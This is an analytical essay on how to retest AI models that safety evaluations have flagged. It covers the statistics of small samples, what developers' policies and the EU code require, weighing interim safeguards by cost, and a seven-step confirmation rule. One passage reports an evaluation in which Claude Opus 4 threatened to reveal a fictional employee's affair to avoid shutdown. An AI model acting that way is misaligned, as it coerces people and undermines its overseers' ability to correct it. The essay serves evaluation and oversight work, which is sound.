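Some tests are too expensive to run more than a few times. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

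The completion rate doubled, but the results are compatible with no difference between the checkpoints. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts. The 95% intervals are about 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 completions out of 10 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

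If a developer had set an alert threshold at half of all attempts, only the newer checkpoint would have crossed it. But a model with a true completion rate of 45% would complete three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. A tester needs 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%.

The two checkpoints may still differ, even though the result is compatible with no difference. Bowyer and colleagues describe Fisher's test as too cautious for small samples. A Bayesian comparison that starts with all completion rates equally likely gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never completed. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at that simulation,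 two equally capable checkpoints would show a combined gap this large across both simulations about 7% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* calls the later version "much stronger". The results from these two simulations support that claim but are not conclusive. Counting completed steps would use more of the information in each attempt than counting only full successes. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps, so many of its failed attempts must have got partway through.

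### When the retest finds nothing

The common interval fails completely when a model never fails. Its standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that failure was impossible. A better limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean retest became unlikely. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives:

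highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 clean runs, at the 95% upper confidence limit. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

Demanding no failures will also reject many acceptable models. If the developer wants to show that the rate is below 0.1%, a model with a true rate of 0.05% has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. The developer can instead plan a longer test that allows one or two failures. With one failure, the limit is about 4.7 / n, so 4,700 runs would be enough, and with two it is about 6.3 / n.

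The runs also have to cover enough different scenarios. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures, the 3,000 runs put an upper limit of 0.1% on the average failure rate in those 30 scenarios. But if 10% of all possible scenarios reliably made the model fail, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them about 4% of the time.

A clean retest does the least to clear a flag based on a single act. The hypothetical model A copied a password in one of 1,000 runs and in none of the next 1,000. The retest alone limits the rate to about 0.3%, which is above the 0.1% measured in the first round, so the two results do not conflict. Together they give an estimate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from about 0.001% to 0.28%. If someone has verified from the transcript that the model took the password, more clean runs can lower this estimate but never bring it to zero. At a rate of 0.05%,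 the model would copy about 500 passwords in a million similar opportunities.

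## What should a developer do before and after the retest?

Before a retest, a developer has to decide how to handle the flagged model in the meantime and which results will confirm or overturn the flag. Company policies and the European Union's code of practice often call for reassessment after a warning, but they give little guidance on how many runs it takes or how certain the answer has to be.

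### What the current rules require

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level, with help from internal and external experts as needed. It then draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards. If Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may also change the alert threshold, normally by raising it.

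Raising the threshold can be sensible, because an alert that every new model triggers is useless as a warning. But the company that judged the alert harmless also sets the threshold for the next one. The framework's risk management process doesn't specify a number of repeat runs or a margin of error, and it doesn't require independent confirmation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on argument than on fixed tests. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The rules for these reports call for evaluation results and internal criticism of the methods, but do not require repeat runs or error bars.

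Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. It must also get one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for it. Reviewers assess Anthropic's reasoning and have about 30 days to comment. They do not have to rerun any tests, so they may endorse an argument without confirming the result behind it.

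An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, came closer to a confirmation rule. When a model needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to run a follow-up capability assessment to confirm that it did not need even stronger ones. If the company could not install the required safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk in other ways until it could.

According to Business Standard, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines automated tests with deeper assessments that involve experts and external researchers. Business Standard's description doesn't include a minimum number of runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company gathered more evidence on Astra and ran additional evaluations before it confirmed the August warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the framework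 is changing.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), is the most demanding of these documents. Companies that sign it may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable with a safety margin. If they don't, or if they can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead.

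The required second assessment therefore comes after the safeguards, and it need not repeat the original test. The code also requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three.

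The code lets each company choose the size of its safety margin, but the company must consider possible weaknesses in its assessments when doing so. One example the code gives is the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could measure this accuracy by recording every flag and the results of later testing. No company appears to have published such a record.

### What published advice adds

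Guidance on running a good test is more specific than the rules. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task. It also suggests publishing some test items and keeping others hidden, so that outsiders can judge the test without future models learning all the answers. A tester can then use hidden items for a retest.

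Anthropic published its own recommendations on 13 November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company prioritises defining the measure before testing, checking AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise. Business Standard adds that Anthropic recommends fresh and varied test data, and warns that AI graders may favour long responses or models from their own developer.

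Anthropic also recommends simulated conversations in which a second AI model plays the user and adapts to each reply. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Longer conversations give it more chances to fail, so a retest has to use conversations of the same length as the first test.

The most detailed advice on reporting comes from McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities that they developed in consultation with 23 experts. Several of its items are directly relevant to retests. A report should give the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and the exact model version. It should specify which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would prove its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It should also describe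 notable disagreements and give the time staff had to interpret the results before release.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. The guide from the International Network, which brings together nine countries and the EU, doesn't cover how to interpret results or propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave. A developer with two conflicting results can learn from these documents how to report them, but not which one to act on.

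### When to act before the flag is confirmed

If a flag is false, acting on it wastes money and time. If it is true, ignoring it lets the harm happen. An example with invented costs shows how to weigh these errors. Suppose a retest takes four weeks and the developer has three options until it is finished:

- Keep the model in normal use. If it is bad, it will do an average of $100 million worth of harm in the four weeks.
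- Add safeguards that are easy to remove later, such as closer monitoring and access for vetted users only. They cost $2 million and prevent 80% of the harm.
- Withdraw the model, which costs $20 million and prevents all of the harm.

If p is the probability that the model is bad, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

normal use = 100p

safeguards = 2 + 20p

withdrawal = 20

Safeguards have a lower expected loss than normal use once p is above 2.5%, and withdrawal has a lower expected loss than safeguards only once p is above 90%. The table applies these losses to the earlier test, which flags 5% of sound models and 80% of bad ones, in a population where 5% of models are bad.

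| Results so far | Chance the model is bad | Normal use | Safeguards | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1.1% | $1.1m | $2.2m | $20m |
| One flag | 46% | $46m | $11m | $20m |
| A flag, then an independent pass | 15% | $15m | $5m | $20m |
| Two independent flags | 93% | $93m | $21m | $20m |

A developer should add the safeguards as soon as a model is flagged once. More than half of the models flagged this way are sound, but the safeguards are cheap enough to be worth adding anyway. The developer should keep them after one successful retest, because it would take three independent passes in a row to bring the probability that the model is bad below 2.5%. With the low first threshold and longer retest described earlier, one pass would be enough, since it leaves only about a 1.2% chance that the model is bad.

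In general, reversible safeguards are worth adding when:

p > cost of the safeguards / (harm if the model is bad × share of harm prevented)

The severity of the harm can matter more than a precise estimate of p. The next table changes only the harm.

| Harm if the model is bad | Add safeguards when p is above | Withdraw the model when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% | never |
| $100 million | 2.5% | 90% |
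| $1 billion | 0.25% | 9% |

For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, any estimate of the harm is a rough guess. A developer can still run the calculation with both a low and a high guess to check whether a decision makes sense under each.

Safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If the safeguards in the example cost $10 million instead of $2 million, the threshold for adding them would rise from 2.5% to 12.5%, still well below the 46% reached after one flag.

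The result depends on who bears the losses, because the company pays for delay while much of the harm falls on other people. If the company counted only the 5% of the harm it expected to pay for, it would add safeguards only when p was above 50%, so it would do nothing after one flag. This is a reason to give outsiders a say in the rule.

The example also assumes that the developer can change course later. McCaslin and colleagues point out that decisions to release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are often irreversible. Safeguards added after release will not reach copies people already have, so the developer should resolve a serious flag before releasing the model.

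### A confirmation rule in seven steps

No published document appears to combine these elements into a rule for retesting a flagged model. The table gives such a rule and separates the parts supported by sources from those inferred from the statistics and cases described earlier.

| Step | Supported by published rules or advice | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence | Record the exact model version and test settings | Save the checkpoint itself and every transcript |
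| 2. Check the test for faults | Compare automated grading with human judgement | Read passes as well as failures, and correct a fault for every model |
| 3. Add interim safeguards | Restrict a model while its risks are not acceptable | Act on an unconfirmed flag, using a cost comparison |
| 4. Test again | Use varied prompts and fresh data | Have two graders score both the old and the new responses |
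| 5. Apply fixed criteria | State in advance what would rule a danger in or out | Allow a verdict of "unresolved", and limit the number of retests |
| 6. Report every run | Give the number of runs, the uncertainty and any disagreements | Include abandoned runs and results under the old threshold |
| 7. Check passes too | Review automated results by hand periodically | Retest some unflagged models in the same way |

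The tester should save the checkpoint, prompts, harness, transcripts, grading instructions and grader version as soon as the flag appears. Without them, the tester may be unable to find the cause later. This happened in the study of four checkpoints, where nobody had saved the number of failed calls to the grader. Simulated conversations are especially hard to recreate, because the simulated user may respond differently each time.

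Next, someone should read the responses. One person can read 20 apparent failures in a day, and should also read some apparent passes, because a faulty grader can miss real failures as well as report false ones. Even if 50 randomly chosen passes were all graded correctly, up to about 6% of the model's passes could still be missed failures. If the reader finds a fault, the tester should correct it for every model and rescore them all. The International Network advises always using the same graders and scoring criteria when comparing models.

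For a severe risk, the developer should put the safeguards in place without waiting for this reading. OpenAI reports that it announced its warning about Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The appropriate safeguards depend on where the model is in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release. A developer who flags a model during research may only need to tighten its isolation. The safeguards should stay until the model meets the criteria for clearing it, even if the retest runs late.

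The retest should use new items from the same source as the originals. The easiest way is to write twice as many items as the first test needs, divide them at random and keep half in reserve. The tester should keep the first grader, so that the scores are comparable, and add a second from a different developer. If both graders score the old and the new responses, the four results can help explain why the model was flagged. The failure rates in these examples are invented.

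| Old items, grader A | Old items, grader B | Fresh items, grader A | Fresh items, grader B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% | The model fails often |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 5% | Bad luck in the first round |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 4% | One grader is wrong |

In the last case, people have to label a sample of the responses on which the graders disagree. Agreement between the graders is weaker evidence because they may share the same mistakes.

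Before the retest, the developer should write down the number of test items, the threshold and what each result will mean. The flag is confirmed if the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold and cleared if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the flag is unresolved, the safeguards stay in place, and the developer may run one longer test planned in advance. If that test is also inconclusive, the developer should treat the flag as confirmed. This last rule is a choice about who bears the uncertainty, and a developer could reasonably choose differently for a minor fault.

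Developers will sometimes learn from a flag that a threshold was in the wrong place. They should then apply a new threshold only to later models, and report how the flagged model did against the old threshold. This would still allow the kind of change Google's framework permits, while letting readers see whether the model had improved or the threshold had moved.

The report should cover every run, including those stopped early or considered faulty. Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report.

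The last step is the easiest to neglect. A developer who rechecks only the flagged models will catch false flags but never a bad model that the first test missed. Suppose a developer tests 100 models, five of them bad, with the same test as before. The table shows the average results if errors in repeat tests are independent.

| Rule | Tests run | Sound models wrongly flagged | Bad models missed |
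|---|---|---|---|
| Test each model once | 100 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Retest only the flagged models, and require two flags | 109 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Test every model twice, and settle disagreements with a third test | 211 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Testing every model at least twice reduces both errors compared with a single test, but it takes about twice as much testing. A compromise that requires less testing is to retest the models that narrowly passed, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample would also provide the missing baseline for flag persistence.

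### Three versions of the rule

The seven steps apply to every flag, but the kind of flag determines what the tester reruns and what would clear the model. The table's entries are inferences, except where the text below it gives a source.

| | Outlier score | Crossed capability threshold | Single serious act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safeguards | Delay wider release and monitor the behaviour in question | Restrict access as if the model had reached the danger level | Stop similar runs and remove the access that the model misused |
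| What to rerun | The model and its peers, on the same fresh items | The same test with no less effort, then a harder one | The same situation many times, with control versions |
| What confirms the flag | The model is worse than its peers by more than a margin set in advance | The evidence cannot place the model safely below the danger level | Logs show that the model did it |
| What clears the flag | The gap is smaller than that margin | Strong evidence places the model below the danger level, with room to spare | Logs show that it did not happen, or that the tester's instructions called for it |

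If a flag is based on an outlier score, a model can lose it because its peers have become worse, so the developer should also compare the model's failure rate with an absolute limit.

For a capability threshold, a developer who wants to clear the model bears the burden of proof. The International Network warns that a test can seriously underestimate a model if the tester doesn't draw out its full ability, for example because the prompt suits other models better. A lower score on a retest with fewer attempts or tokens is therefore no reason to clear the model. The EU code lists such underestimates among the reasons for a safety margin.

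A single serious act is an incident, and the developer should first establish what happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats critical safety incidents separately from other risk assessments, in stages from detection and triage to investigation, response and external reporting. The developer should rerun the test later, to estimate how often the model would act this way and under what conditions.

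A test's conditions are easy to misread. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the email of a fictional employee who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. According to Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, the researchers kept removing other options until the harmful one was the best remaining, though the model could still have accepted being replaced.

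The model did make the threat, but how often it did so in that scenario is weak evidence of how often it would in ordinary use. A tester could learn more from control versions of the scenario that each change one detail, such as removing the planned shutdown or giving the model a harmless way to object. If the model makes the threat in every version, the shutdown is not what prompts it. If it makes the threat only when the researchers have blocked every alternative, the developer knows which situations to prevent or monitor.

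### Objections to the rule

Critics could object that retesting gives a developer a respectable way to dismiss bad news. In a worse case from the drug industry, cited by McCaslin and colleagues, Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. People who want to ignore the results of safety tests can also use criticism of those tests as an excuse. In 2025 AISI criticised many tests of whether models scheme, or secretly work against their developers' wishes, because the tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Transformer reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, took this as proof that the method was flawed. AISI's researchers had asked for better tests because they took the risk seriously.

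A developer can also use statistics to get the answer it wants. A bad model that passes 20% of retests has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. A developer who never retests can still dismiss a result by calling it a fluke. The rule makes both tactics harder because it limits the number of retests, requires a report on every run and keeps the safeguards in place until there is enough evidence to clear the model.

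This reply works only if the developer follows the rule. If the developer lodged the rule with an outside body before the first test, any later change to it would be visible. For models already on the market, signatories to the EU code may not retaliate against outside evaluators who keep to certain conditions, and normally may not delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

Another objection is that the rule is too slow and expensive. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules and that staff and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure. A company that spends a month on a false alarm may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

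Interim safeguards allow the company to keep using the model during the retest. In the cost example, four weeks of safeguards cost a tenth as much as four weeks without the model. The first steps, saving files, reading transcripts and regrading old responses, are also cheap and may expose a false flag within days, before the company pays for new runs. McCaslin and colleagues add that time pressure increases the risk of errors and misjudgements.

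The reply is weaker for tests that take experts weeks to run, such as the virology trials. A developer may not be able to afford a second trial. The verdict is then "unresolved", and the safeguards become a long-term expense. The reply also fails if a test flags nearly every new model. In that case, the developer should assume that new models have the capability, install the safeguards as standard and look for a harder test.

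The remaining objection is that developers keep training their models, so the flagged checkpoint may be several versions old by the time a month-long retest ends.

A saved checkpoint solves part of this problem because the tester can finish measuring the flagged model. The developer then has to decide what the result means for later versions. Google reassesses a later version when it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the change could undermine the reasons for considering its risks acceptable. The EU code's safety margin has to allow for improvements after an assessment.

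It would be safer to carry flags over to later versions more readily than clearances. A more capable successor would inherit a confirmed or unresolved capability flag until the developer had evidence about the successor itself. A clearance would apply only to the tested checkpoint and to versions that the developer could show were no more capable. If the developer has tried to repair a flagged behaviour, a side-by-side test of the old and new checkpoints would determine whether the successor keeps the flag.
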